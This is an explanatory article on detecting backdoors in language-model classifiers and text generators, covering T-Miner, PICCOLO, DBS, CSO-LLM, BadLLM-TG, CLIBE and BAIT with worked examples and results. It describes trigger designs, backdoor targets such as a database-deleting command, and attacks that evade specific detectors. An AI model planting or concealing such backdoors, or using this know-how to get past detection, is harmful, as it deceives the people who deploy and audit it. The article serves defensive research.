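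T-Miner caught all 240 backdoored models in the main test and wrongly flagged 3 of 240 clean ones, an accuracy of 99.4% over all 480. The paper gives 98.75%, which is the accuracy on the clean models alone. The three false alarms all came from restaurant reviews, with word combinations such as "delicious gem phenomenal".

It rarely recovered a whole phrase, though. With 60 models for each trigger length, it found every one-word trigger, but only 16 two-word triggers, 2 three-word triggers and no four-word triggers in full. Part of a trigger was often enough to detect the backdoor. For "white stuffed meatballs", it found only "stuffed", but the combination "goto stuffed wonderful" flipped 98% of the nonsense texts and stood out as an outlier.

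Most of these classifiers were LSTMs, and the only transformer was a small one. On full-sized transformers, T-Miner did little better than guessing. Shen and colleagues measured 50% to 52% accuracy on sentiment models from the TrojAI competition, and Liu and colleagues measured an ROC-AUC of 0.53 on a wider collection. In one set of 326 backdoored models with multi-token triggers, T-Miner produced no working trigger for 283. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the generator's training data, which would have to cover the whole range of possible triggers. The two papers share most of their authors and each proposes a rival method, so they aren't independent checks.

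### A probability for every word

PICCOLO, the method of Liu and colleagues, drops the generator and adjusts the probabilities directly. The defender has the model and up to 20 clean sentences for each label, and tests each label as a possible target:

1. Insert an unknown word into the clean sentences. Represent it as a list of about 7,000 probabilities, one for each word in a vocabulary of common words.
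2. Multiply this list by a table that records how the model's tokenizer splits each word. The result is a mixture of tokens in each of seven slots, because the longest word on the list has seven tokens. Padding fills the unused slots.
3. Multiply the mixtures by the model's embedding table, which gives a weighted average of token embeddings for each slot.
4. Run the sentences through the rest of the model, and use gradients to adjust the probabilities so that the target label becomes more likely.
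5. Take the most probable words and test whether they force the label.

The multiplications in steps 2 and 3 replace the table lookups where gradients normally stop. For a known word, the list is all zeros except for a single 1, so the multiplications return the same embeddings as the lookups. The altered model then behaves like the original, provided the padding has no effect.

Other researchers had already replaced the second lookup, from tokens to embeddings. GBDA, a method for making adversarial examples that Liu and colleagues adapted for comparison, searches over token probabilities instead of words. It failed on the model with the trigger "immensity" (the tokens "im", "men" and "sity"). GBDA adjusted its three token slots independently, and the same three tokens, "im", "van" and "duty", ranked highest in every slot. Combinations of these tokens flipped the model's predictions for at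 most 70% of the test sentences, while the real trigger flipped them all.

PICCOLO ties the pieces of a word together. Suppose that "immensity" has a probability of 0.6 and "way", a single token, has 0.4. The last three slots then contain:

| Slot | From "immensity" | From "way" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% "im" | 40% padding |
| 6 | 60% "men" | 40% padding |
| 7 | 60% "sity" | 40% "way" |

If the search raises the weight of "immensity" to 0.7, the word's three tokens rise together, so the search can't raise "sity" without raising the rest of some word that contains it. When Liu and colleagues made PICCOLO search over separate tokens instead, its accuracy on one competition set fell from 90.7% to 81.9%. In another set, GBDA missed 197 of 357 backdoored models whose triggers contained multi-token words, and PICCOLO detected 160 of those 197.

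### Judging a model by part of its trigger

Long triggers are still hard to find even with gradients restored. One competition model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it worked well, but the three words "discern belief commentator" did. After the search, "commentator" was only the 330th most probable word, so testing every set of three words among the top 330 would mean about 6 million combinations.

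Liu and colleagues therefore don't require the exact trigger. For each likely word, they test whether the model's decision depends unusually strongly on that word, a property they call discriminativity. They expect this dependence in a backdoored model because its training data closely linked the trigger's words to one label.

The test compares two lists of numbers. The first is the weights θ of a simple linear classifier. The defender inserts the word into half of a set of sentences and trains the classifier to identify that half, using the numbers that represent each sentence (768 of them in BERT). The weights show which of these numbers indicate the word's presence. In a trial with an ordinary BERT and 500 random words, such classifiers averaged more than 90% accuracy.

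The second list, I, measures how much each of the 768 numbers matters to the suspect model's decision. The defender varies one number across its normal range, holds the others fixed, and records how far the target label's score moves relative to the original label's. The word's discriminativity is the sum of the products:

d = θ₁I₁ + θ₂I₂ + … + θ₇₆₈I₇₆₈

Suppose θ and I each have only three numbers, and θ is (0.9, 0.1, −0.2). If I is (5.0, 0.3, 0.5), the model relies heavily on the first number, which records the word, and d is 4.50 + 0.03 − 0.10 = 4.43. If I is (0.4, 0.5, 3.0), the model relies mostly on something else, and d is −0.19. The defender flags the model if d exceeds a threshold, which Liu and colleagues set by experiment and describe as roughly the highest value that any word reaches in a clean classifier.

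PICCOLO's evaluation used 3,839 models, 1,907 benign and 1,932 trojaned. The models covered seven architectures (five built on transformers, plus an LSTM and a similar older network) and 17 types of backdoor. PICCOLO reached an ROC-AUC of about 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA. Two of the backdoor types had dynamic triggers, and researchers disagree about whether a search for words can reliably catch those.

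PICCOLO thus deals with the missing gradients and the meaningless results, and partly avoids the problem of unknown trigger length. However, its fixed word list may not include a string like "cf". Its discriminativity test might also flag a clean sentiment classifier for depending strongly on "terrible".

### Lowering the temperature

DBS, short for dynamic bound-scaling, is the method of Shen and colleagues. It works with tokens and looks for ten of them at once, representing each as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. Because a free search among such mixtures fools clean models as easily as backdoored ones, DBS gradually forces each mixture towards a single real token, using a setting called the temperature, λ:

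weight of token j = exp(wⱼ ÷ λ) ÷ sum of exp(wₖ ÷ λ) over all tokens k

Here wⱼ is the score that the search adjusts for token j. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with the invented scores 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | "cf" (score 2) | "film" (score 1) | "the" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

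The scores are the same in every row. At a temperature of 2 the mixture matches no word, and at 0.25 it is almost exactly "cf".

DBS starts at a high temperature, where the loss, which measures how far the model is from giving the target label, changes smoothly and a wide region around the real trigger gives good results. It then narrows that region in stages. At a low temperature such as 0.25, the loss has many steep peaks and dips, so a search that starts there tends to get stuck on a valid token that doesn't work.

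DBS checks the loss at regular intervals and halves the temperature if the loss is small. Otherwise, it backtracks by multiplying the temperature by 5, up to a maximum of 2, and adding random noise to the scores. In the example, backtracking from 0.25 would raise the temperature to 1.25 and cut the weight of "cf" from 98.2% to 60.6% even before the noise, leaving more weight for other tokens. DBS accepts a trigger only when every mixture has become a single token and the loss is still small.

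Backtracking works because a defender can recognise a bad result. A real trigger must force the target label on nearly every sentence, so a large loss shows that the search has gone wrong. In most optimisation problems, by contrast, the solver cannot tell whether a better solution exists elsewhere.

Shen and colleagues tested DBS with and without each part, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each of three tasks. The full method was 93% to 98% accurate. With the temperature held constant, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%. In one task, this version caught 19 of the 20 backdoored models but also flagged 15 of the 20 clean ones. Without backtracking, accuracy was 85% to 90%, and DBS missed more backdoored models.

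DBS flags a model if the best trigger it finds for any label has a loss below a threshold. Shen and colleagues set the threshold using competition models they knew to be clean or backdoored. Neural Cleanse's arithmetic fails on two classes because it compares a model's labels with each other, and DBS avoids this problem by comparing the model with other models. But the defender needs a suitable collection of models already labelled as clean or backdoored.

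The main tests used competition models for sentiment, for finding names in text, and for answering questions by marking a passage. The paper's introduction counts 1,584 of them, while its results section gives 1,548, which is also what the separate groups add up to. These are the accuracies on the competition's test models:

| Task | DBS | UAT | ASCC | Genetic search | T-Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
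| Sentiment | 95.4% | 85.4% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 52.0% |
| Finding names | 91.6% | 89.7% | 68.6% | 63.8% | not tested |
| Answering questions | 90.5% | 78.3% | 69.5% | 66.7% | not tested |

UAT, ASCC and genetic search come from research on adversarial examples. Like DBS, ASCC uses mixtures of tokens, while UAT moves from one real token to another, using gradients to estimate which will work better. DBS beat UAT by about 10 to 12 points on two tasks but by only 2 on the third. Shen and colleagues ran genetic search and T-Miner on only a sample of the models because both are slow. T-Miner took about 51 minutes on a sentiment model, while DBS took less than 4.

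The DBS paper also reports tests on 120 models with three more advanced attacks. DBS was right 95% of the time when the trigger was a sentence structure and 100% when it was a pattern of synonyms. In the third attack, the attacker trained the model to ignore incomplete triggers, which shrinks the region that the search has to find. DBS was right 87.5% of the time on this attack, but with a threshold of 1 instead of the 0.3 used for the other two. A defender who had to choose one threshold beforehand would probably do worse.

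The search could still mistake ordinary sentiment words for triggers. For the sentiment models, Shen and colleagues therefore added a clean model to the search to make sure that the words it found were neutral. Li and colleagues at Penn State point out that a defender who has a clean model for the task could simply use it instead of the suspect one.

### Back to real tokens

Li and colleagues (2025) returned to searching among real tokens. They rank the single tokens left after applying their blacklist and keep the best 20. They then try adding every remaining token to each of these, keep the best 20 pairs, and repeat for triples. For a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this search tests at most about 3 million candidates, counting each position of the added token separately, instead of the 27 trillion possible triples.

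Their score for a candidate has two parts, and lower is better:

score = margin + λ × similarity

The margin is the probability of the correct label minus that of the target, averaged over clean reviews with the candidate inserted. It falls as the candidate gets better at forcing the target. Similarity is the penalty for resembling genuine reviews with the target label, calculated from the model's internal representations, and it can catch natural words that the blacklist missed. (This λ is just a weight and has nothing to do with temperature.)

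The penalty helped the search recover the planted phrase "Tell me seriously", which ranked first among the triples in one model and second in another. The same group then tested a revised penalty far more widely than in the first study, which used ten small models. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) look at how a candidate changes the representation of a review. Adding "Effective" to a negative review moves its representation towards those of positive reviews. The real trigger also forces the label "positive", but it moves the representation in a rather different direction. The new similarity measures how closely the candidate's movement matches the direction from negative to positive reviews.

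In a backdoored Flan-T5-small, "Effective" had the best margin of all single tokens and "seriously" ranked 830th. With λ at 50, the scores were

- "Effective": 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.59
- "seriously": 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.80

and "seriously" rose to second place, while "Effective" fell to 2,354th. (The published ranks of some other tokens don't quite follow from the published numbers, but they show the same large shift.)

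CSO-LLM comes in two versions. One searches tokens and recovers a trigger, while the other searches embeddings and only decides whether the model has a backdoor. Li and colleagues tested both on two sizes each of Qwen3 and Flan-T5, fine-tuned on film reviews or on seven topics of Yahoo questions. The trigger was either the single token "mb" or the three-token phrase. The table shows how many of 20 backdoored models each method caught with the correct target, combining clean-label attacks with attacks that changed the labels:

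| Model and task | Trigger | CSO-LLM, tokens | CSO-LLM, embeddings | PICCOLO | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, topics | 1 token | 19 | 19 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, topics | 3 tokens | 19 | 16 | 1 | 7 |
| Flan-T5-small, film reviews | 1 token | 20 | 19 | 18 | 7 |
| Flan-T5-small, film reviews | 3 tokens | 19 | 20 | 13 | 5 |

Trigger length made little difference to the token version. It also recovered the single token in all 40 of these models, and 112 of the 120 tokens in the longer triggers. DBS recovered 6 of those 120, and PICCOLO recovered 10. PICCOLO could not recover "mb" because it isn't on PICCOLO's word list, but it still flagged most of the film-review models with this trigger.

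Across all eight pairings of model and task, the token version wrongly flagged 5 of 80 clean models and the embedding version 10. Without the penalty on natural triggers, the token search flagged 76 of the 80 and almost never identified the right target in a backdoored model. The embedding search worked reasonably well with the penalty, even though it wasn't restricted to real words, so in these tests the meaning of words was a bigger obstacle than their discreteness.

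DBS had earlier achieved over 90% accuracy, but in Li and colleagues' tests it flagged 9 of 10 clean Qwen3-4B models and 7 of 10 clean Flan-T5-small models. One likely reason is that they assume a defender with no clean models for the task, while DBS had used such models to set its threshold and keep its sentiment words neutral. Li and colleagues also adapted the older methods to larger models themselves and reduced PICCOLO's maximum trigger length from seven to three.

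Like BDMMT, CSO-LLM has the defender plant a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model. CSO-LLM uses the trigger "nb cf", and the defender then chooses the settings, a layer and a value of λ, that best reveal the backdoor.

An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that it applies to. The token version still detected all ten models when the trigger was "magnificent", but both versions missed all ten when it was "fabulous magnificent". The two-word attack was less precise, because other positive words, such as "excellent", also flipped the label, with a median success rate of 42%. ONION could also remove both trigger words from incoming text, but this lowered clean accuracy by 4%.

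The search is also slow. On Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3 model in the tests, the token version took 1,400 minutes per model, compared with 20 for the embedding version and 8 for DBS. Because the search builds triggers one token at a time, it works only if some part of the trigger scores well alone. A phrase like the seven-word one on which simple combinations failed in PICCOLO might be discarded in the first round.

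### Asking a language model for candidates

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, use a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to choose the words. The defender first trains a BERT classifier on a poisoned training set. The defender assumes the target label is the most common one among the 5% of examples on which BERT's confidence varied most early in training. Llama reads examples with that label and describes any suspicious pattern. It then adds the pattern to texts with other labels, BERT classifies them, and Llama revises its description according to how strongly BERT's predictions favour the target label.

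In one run, Llama picked "cf" out of a poisoned review and inserted it into a clean one. This flipped BERT's prediction, changing its scores for the two labels from 2.5 and −2.9 to −2.7 and 3.0. Using Llama avoids two of the obstacles, because no gradients pass through the text and Llama writes real words. Llama can also describe a style or sentence structure, which a list of token probabilities can't.

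Zhang and colleagues use the triggers to remove the backdoor, by retraining BERT on triggered texts with their correct labels. Averaged over four attacks and three datasets, the attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 14.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. Clean accuracy fell most on film reviews with a syntactic trigger, from 90.6% to 70.3%.

BadLLM-TG has a basic weakness as a detector because its first step always outputs a target label, even if nobody has poisoned the data. The attackers in these tests poisoned at least 10% of the training set and usually 20%, far more than the 1% that Dai and Chen needed, so Llama had plenty of examples to learn from. A defender who has only a downloaded model has no poisoned examples to give Llama.

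## CLIBE: triggers made of style and syntax

PICCOLO and DBS look for trigger words, but a backdoor with a dynamic trigger may not depend on any. CLIBE, which Zeng and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, is designed to detect such backdoors in a finished transformer classifier. The defender needs no triggered text and searches the model's weights instead of its vocabulary.

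### One style, many wordings

Zeng and colleagues tested three kinds of dynamic trigger, all of which software can add automatically:

- **Syntax.** The sentence opens with a subordinate clause, as in "If you have a place in your heart for Smokey Robinson, you can resist."
- **Style.** A program recasts the text as poetry, song lyrics or formal prose. A complaint about a restaurant with no host or servers came out as "we came to the empty building by the way side".
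- **Machine-written continuation.** A language model extends the text, as in *Hidden Backdoors*.

Two reviews rewritten as poetry may share no word that marks them as poetry. Inserting a word from one of them into an ordinary review doesn't make that review poetry, so a model with a poetry trigger is unlikely to change its label. A search for trigger words may therefore have nothing to find, however good its gradients are.

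The rewritten texts are not always as natural as dynamic triggers are supposed to be. In Zeng and colleagues' examples, a "clockwork radio" became a "brake machine radio", and a technique for spotting forged signatures became one for creating them. A careful reader might notice such changes, but ONION would still have difficulty detecting them.

### A tint over the whole picture

A colour filter does something similar to an image. Suppose the trigger is an orange tint that replaces 20% of every pixel's colour in a 32×32 picture. To reproduce it, Neural Cleanse needs a mask with the value 0.2 at all 1,024 positions, which gives the mask a size of about 205. On road signs of this resolution, Neural Cleanse stopped working when the trigger grew beyond a solid 14×14 square, which has a size of 196, so it would probably miss the faint tint too. Wang, Mei and colleagues found the same weakness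 with changes of artistic style.

A simple colour filter applies the same short formula to every pixel, so a defender who suspects one can replace the mask with the filter's few settings and search those with gradients. No comparable formula turns a review into poetry, which Zeng and colleagues name as one of their two main difficulties. The other is that the defender doesn't know which of the many possible styles and structures to look for.

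### Changing the model instead of the sentence

CLIBE leaves the sentences as they are and alters the model:

1. Collect reference sentences. The defender takes a general collection of text, such as 750,000 passages from Wikipedia, and uses any working model for the task to pick out relevant ones. The defender then keeps those that the suspect model labels with high confidence, up to 500 per label.
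2. Choose a source label and a target label, for example "toxic" and "non-toxic", and set aside up to 80 of the sentences with the source label.
3. Adjust the weights of one attention layer slightly until the model gives those 80 sentences the target label.
4. Run the altered model on the remaining sentences with the source label, usually about 420. For each, calculate the logit difference, which is the target label's raw score minus the highest raw score of any other label.
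5. Calculate the entropy of these differences, which measures how widely they scatter.
6. Repeat for every pair of labels, and flag the model if the lowest entropy is below 2.0.

The weight change in step 3 has to stay small, because a large enough change can make any model give every input the same label. CLIBE multiplies each of about 1.8 million weights by 1 + δ and limits the size of δ. The limit allows a typical change of about 7% per weight for BERT and about 4% for RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with a different training recipe.

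A transformer can also memorise 80 sentences. CLIBE therefore lets the altered layer affect only the first ten token positions, and fills the other positions with the unaltered model's activations for a different reference sentence. The search also favours changes that bring the 80 sentences' representations closer together, since triggered texts tend to cluster.

For step 5, the defender sorts the differences into bins 0.5 wide and calculates

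entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of values in a bin. If the values spread evenly over n bins, the entropy is ln n:

| Bins | Width covered | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.08 |
| 18 | 9 | 2.89 |

Zeng and colleagues compared two toxic-comment models in detail and found an entropy of 1.11 for the backdoored model and 2.89 for the clean one. These are the entropies of values spread evenly over about 3 and 18 bins. The threshold of 2.0 is roughly the entropy of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

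The scatter is a safer score than the average difference, because an attacker can lower the average by training the model to give triggered texts only 60% confidence in the target, say, instead of 99%. The values then shrink but stay close together. Entropy ignores sign, however, so a change that failed on every sentence by the same margin would also score low. This can't have happened often in the tests, because few clean models fell below the threshold.

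### Why the change should carry over

A model with a poetry backdoor has learned to associate poetic style with the target label. The neurons behind this association stay mostly inactive on ordinary text, but Zeng and colleagues argue that a small change in the weights can activate them without the trigger. Once active, they outweigh the sentence's content, so nearly every sentence should get the target label with similar confidence. A clean model has no such association, so the search must find a weight change that happens to work on 80 particular sentences, and that change may have little effect on others.

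Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this for a much simpler classifier, a two-layer convolutional network. A text is a sequence of random vectors scattered around +μ for the target class and −μ for the other class, and the trigger shifts the average of the first vector. The network should output +1 or −1. The proof assumes that training has found the best possible weights, that μ is long, and that the trigger's shift is short by comparison. Let η be the largest error that either network makes on almost all of its inputs. The proof then allows the weights to change by up to a fraction ε of their overall size, where ε is less than a quarter. For almost all texts outside the target class:

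- the clean network's output stays at or below −0.5 + 1.5η, whatever the change
- at least one change raises the backdoored network's output to 1 − 1.01η or more

With η at 0.1, the clean network's output can't exceed −0.35, while the backdoored network's can reach about 0.90, a confident prediction of the target. A backdoor can therefore make a small change in the weights enough to produce the target label.

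The theorem doesn't cover attention layers or real sentences, and it proves that a suitable change exists but not that a search on 80 sentences will find it. The trigger in the proof also shifts the same position in the same average direction every time, so it resembles an inserted word at least as much as it resembles a style.

To plot the loss landscape, Zeng and colleagues moved a transformer's weights in two random directions and measured the target label's lead over the other labels on 80 sentences from other classes. The surface had three peaks where the target clearly led for a model with the continuation trigger, and none for a clean model. Each plot is a two-dimensional slice through a space with millions of dimensions, so the plots illustrate the idea but can't establish it.

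A comparison of ten backdoored models with ten clean ones gives better evidence. After the search had altered the weights, the surface around the result was much flatter in the backdoored models, and other research links flat surfaces to changes that carry over to new data. Another plot shows similar peaks for a static backdoor, which suggests that CLIBE's signal comes from backdoors in general.

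### Results on style, syntax and generated text

The main tests used BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets: short film reviews (SST-2), Yelp reviews, toxic comments (Jigsaw) and news topics (AG News). Zeng and colleagues trained 40 backdoored models for each combination of trigger, dataset and transformer, and compared them with 40 clean ones. They report an average F1 score above 0.90 and an average ROC-AUC above 0.95. F1 combines misses and false alarms:

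F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

On film reviews with a syntactic trigger, CLIBE caught 30 of the 40 backdoored BERT models and wrongly flagged one clean model, for an F1 score of 0.85. That was its lowest score in these 24 combinations, and its average was 0.95.

The table gives the ROC-AUC for each kind of trigger, averaged over the eight combinations of dataset and transformer. FreeEagle and MM-BD are image detectors that Zeng and colleagues adapted to text.

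| Trigger | CLIBE | PICCOLO | DBS | FreeEagle | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Style | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Syntax | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The comparison favored the older methods in one respect, because Zeng and colleagues chose the best threshold for each of them after seeing the results but kept CLIBE's at 2.0 throughout. They had tuned CLIBE's layer and its limit on weight changes using 16 clean news-topic models, and the same settings worked on the other three datasets.

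FreeEagle and MM-BD look for one class whose score stands out from the rest. Like Neural Cleanse, they have few scores to compare when a model has only two labels. FreeEagle still detected style and syntax triggers better than either method that searches for trigger words. It also beat CLIBE on RoBERTa toxic-comment classifiers with a syntactic trigger, with an ROC-AUC of 0.99 against 0.91.

CLIBE was weaker when the trigger worked only on texts from one class, such as sports news. It detected 96% of these backdoored models when the trigger was a style, 75% when it was a continuation and 58% when it was a sentence structure. For sentence-structure triggers, PICCOLO ranked the models slightly better than CLIBE, with an ROC-AUC of 0.78 against 0.76.

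Zeng and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector. When they trained backdoored models to vary widely in their confidence on triggered texts, CLIBE still caught more than 90% of those with style and continuation triggers and more than 70% of those with syntactic ones. In other tests, they kept the backdoor out of the layer that the defender alters. CLIBE detected 97% of the models when they restored that layer's original weights, and all 20 when they hid the backdoor entirely in earlier layers. An outside team motivated to break CLIBE might find a more effective attack.

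### Can a search for words find a sentence structure?

The low scores for PICCOLO and DBS conflict with the results in their original papers. PICCOLO reports that it could recover typical openings of the syntactic trigger, such as "when you" and "if you". DBS reports 95% accuracy on models with a sentence-structure trigger. Zeng and colleagues answer that such success depends heavily on which clean sentences the defender happens to use.

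The CLIBE paper tested the 12 most common openings of triggered film reviews on ordinary reviews, using ten backdoored BERT models. "When you" opened 32% of the triggered reviews and "if you" opened 21%, so this trigger favours certain words. But "when you" changed the label of only 41% of the ordinary reviews, and "if you" changed 37%. The two together changed 63%, while rewriting the whole sentence worked more than 99% of the time.

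A defender usually runs the search on about 20 sentences, and by luck a phrase may do better on those than on reviews in general. Suppose that a phrase works on 60% of a set of 400 reviews and the defender draws 20 of them at random. Zeng and colleagues calculate these chances:

| The phrase works on | Chance |
|---|---|
| at least 16 of the 20 | 4.7% |
| at least 18 of the 20 | 0.3% |

A defender who flags a model only when a phrase works on 80% or 90% of the sentences would therefore almost always miss this backdoor. The defender would have to already know the trigger to choose 20 sentences on which the phrase works well.

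The calculation is sound for a single phrase fixed in advance, but PICCOLO and DBS search thousands of words for ones that work on the 20 sentences, so they have many more chances to succeed. They have the same chances on clean models, though. Zeng and colleagues found that PICCOLO often recovered words with high success rates from clean toxic-comment models, so a high success rate alone can't distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one.

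A stronger objection to the comparison is that Zeng and colleagues scored PICCOLO by the success rate of the words it recovered and left out its discriminativity test. That test is meant for triggers that the search finds only in part, and "When you" is arguably such a case. They say the backdoored models did not depend notably on the recovered words, but their scores don't show this.

Their own results also include an exception to the claim that word searches can't find dynamic triggers. On RoBERTa models for film reviews, DBS separated backdoored from clean models perfectly when the trigger was a style or a continuation. On RoBERTa models for toxic comments, it caught none of the 40 with a style trigger. Perhaps rewriting short reviews in a given style repeats the same few words often enough for the search to find them. Some dynamic backdoors leave recoverable words, but a defender can't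 count on it. How well PICCOLO and DBS detect syntax triggers will stay uncertain until someone without a rival method tests them on both teams' models.

### Scanning 49 public models

Zeng and colleagues then ran CLIBE on 49 transformer models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month. Three scored below 2.0. Two of these were probably false alarms, since they scored about 1.9 and made few mistakes on texts with the three kinds of trigger. CLIBE had wrongly flagged about 3% of the clean models in the main tests, so one or two false alarms among 49 models are to be expected.

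The third model, a BERT classifier for toxic comments, scored 1.1. It had been downloaded more than 190,000 times in the month before the researchers checked in April 2024. It misclassified 96% of test texts when they added machine-written continuations. They concluded that it probably contained a backdoor of this kind and told Hugging Face, which suggested that they discuss the model on its forum.

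The low score and the 96% error rate are separate pieces of evidence that together show something is wrong with the model, but they don't show that anyone planted it. Zeng and colleagues had neither poisoned training data nor an account of how the model's makers trained it, and they call the backdoor a hypothesis. The model may have learned by itself that long, fluent or repetitive text is harmless, which would make this a natural trojan. In either case, a website that relies on the model to moderate comments has a problem. A continuation can also soften a comment or bury the insult in bland text. The obvious check is to run the same texts through several clean toxicity classifiers, but the paper doesn't report one.

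### From labels to generated text

Zeng and colleagues extended CLIBE to models that generate text by attaching a toxicity classifier to the suspect model's output. They then altered the model's weights until it generated toxic text in response to a few ordinary passages, and measured how much the change carried over to other passages. Like PICCOLO and DBS, CLIBE uses weighted mixtures of words in place of the generated words so that gradients can pass through.

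CLIBE caught 90% to 100% of the backdoored models with about 125 million parameters. Of the backdoored models with 1.3 billion parameters, it caught all 20 based on GPT-Neo and 16 of the 20 based on OPT. It wrongly flagged at most 5% of clean models in any group. The backdoored models had static triggers, such as the name of a company or person, so the tests don't show whether CLIBE can find a style trigger in a model that writes text.

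Such triggers have now been demonstrated in larger models. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that backdoors tied to a text's emotional tone survived word-level filtering and the clustering of training examples. They found that comparing the suspect model with a trusted clean one as it generates text offered some protection, but a defender who has downloaded a model from a stranger often has no clean version to compare it with.

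CLIBE's extension also requires the defender to know what kind of bad output to look for. A toxicity classifier does not help if the backdoor makes a model insert insecure code or give wrong answers to sums. In their conference slides, Zeng and colleagues add that CLIBE is hard to extend to backdoors that make a model output a fixed sequence of words whenever the trigger appears.

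## BAIT: models that write text instead of choosing a label

Shen, Cheng and colleagues built a detector for backdoors that make a model write one fixed sentence, and presented it as *BAIT* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. (Shen also led the work on DBS.)

BAIT gives two examples of backdoors in models that write text. In the first, a chatbot normally answers a question about the 2024 election neutrally, but if the message contains both "Asian" and "#election24#", it replies "Micheal! He is the best!" In the second, the trigger "cf cf" makes a model that manages a news database write a command to delete everything in it.

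### Two unknowns at once

A defender can use trigger inversion to test each of a classifier's labels in turn, but a model that writes text has no fixed set of labels to test. The backdoor's target could be any sequence of tokens, and Meta's LLaMA2-7B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 32,000. A seven-token target could therefore be any of 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, sequences, and the defender would have to search for a trigger for each one.

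Finding the trigger would be hard even if the defender knew the target. The trigger has to work on any prompt, while most automated methods for jailbreaking a model (getting it to break its safety rules) find wording that works on a single request. The trigger also has to make the model produce every token of the target. One wrong token can change the rest of the answer, because each token depends on the ones before it.

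Shen and colleagues first tried searching for the trigger and target together. The defender looks for inserted text that makes the model's answers to different prompts agree, and takes the word they agree on as the first word of the target. The defender then searches for the second word, while requiring the trigger to still produce the first. Shen and colleagues tested this with DBS and three other search methods on a LLaMA2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 updates, all four methods had a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target. Each extra word added another requirement, and the loss swung up and down instead of settling.

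### Following a sentence from its first word

BAIT searches only for the target, not the trigger. This is possible because the model learns to predict each token of a response from the prompt and the response so far. If the target in a poisoned example is "Click this link now", the model learns to predict "link" from both the trigger and the preceding words "Click this". A defender who supplies the first word of the target may therefore get the rest without the trigger.

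In outline, the search works like this:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Choose a token from the vocabulary and make it the first token of the answer to every prompt.
3. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, and add the token with the highest average to all 20 answers.
4. Repeat step 3 until the model ends the answer or the answer reaches 20 tokens.
5. Average the probabilities of the added tokens. This is the sequence's Q-score.
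6. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

Suppose that the target is "Click this link now" and the defender has three prompts, which ask for national parks, a simple meal and the latest news. With invented probabilities, the first step might look like this:

| First word | Next word | Parks | Meal | News | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
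| Click | this | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The | two | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| The | easiest | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| The | latest | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

After "The", the model strongly favours a different word for each prompt, so no average is higher than 0.28. After "Click", the prompt hardly affects which word the model favours, and that word's average is 0.90. If the averages for "link", "now" and the end of the answer are 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, the Q-score is (0.90 + 0.97 + 0.98 + 0.99) ÷ 4 = 0.96, and the defender flags the model.

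Twenty prompts give only a rough average, and choosing one wrong word can prevent the defender from recovering the target sentence. Shen and colleagues describe a model with the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". Continuing from "are" produced a sentence about looking for an experienced web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37, so the defender would have wrongly judged the model clean. With 300 prompts or more, the average for "have" settled at 0.68.

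BAIT handles this by looking one token ahead when the choice is close. The best continuation of "We are" had an average probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with an average probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". Looking ahead takes time, so BAIT first calculates the entropy of the averaged probabilities. If the entropy is below 0.5, it takes the top token. If it is between 0.5 and 1.0, BAIT looks ahead from each of the top five tokens. At 1.0 or more, it abandons the word it started from, as it would abandon "The" in the table.

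In a test on ten models, always taking the top token gave an ROC-AUC of 0.70. Always looking ahead raised this to 1.00 but took 51 minutes per model. The entropy rule also reached 1.00 and took 9 minutes.

### What the guarantee assumes

Shen and colleagues prove that the target's tokens should predict each other strongly under two assumptions:

- The trigger and the target occur only in the poisoned examples.
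- After training, the model predicts every token of a response about equally well. If it gives the whole target a probability of α when the trigger is present, and the target has m tokens, each token has a probability of α^(1/m). The same holds for clean responses, with β in place of α.

Let ε be the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned and V the size of the vocabulary. Given the earlier tokens of the target and any prompt, the average probability of the target's token number t is then roughly at least

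ε × α^(2t/m) ÷ [ε × α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) × (1 − β^(1/m)) ÷ (V − 1)]

The argument uses Bayes' rule. An answer that begins with the target's words comes either from a poisoned example or from a clean one that happens to begin the same way, and the two terms in the square brackets represent these possibilities. For a LLaMA3-8B model, Shen and colleagues use α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10. With a vocabulary of about 128,000, the term for clean examples is then about 0.000001, which is negligible. At the last token, the bound is 0.0064 ÷ 0.0082, or 0.78.

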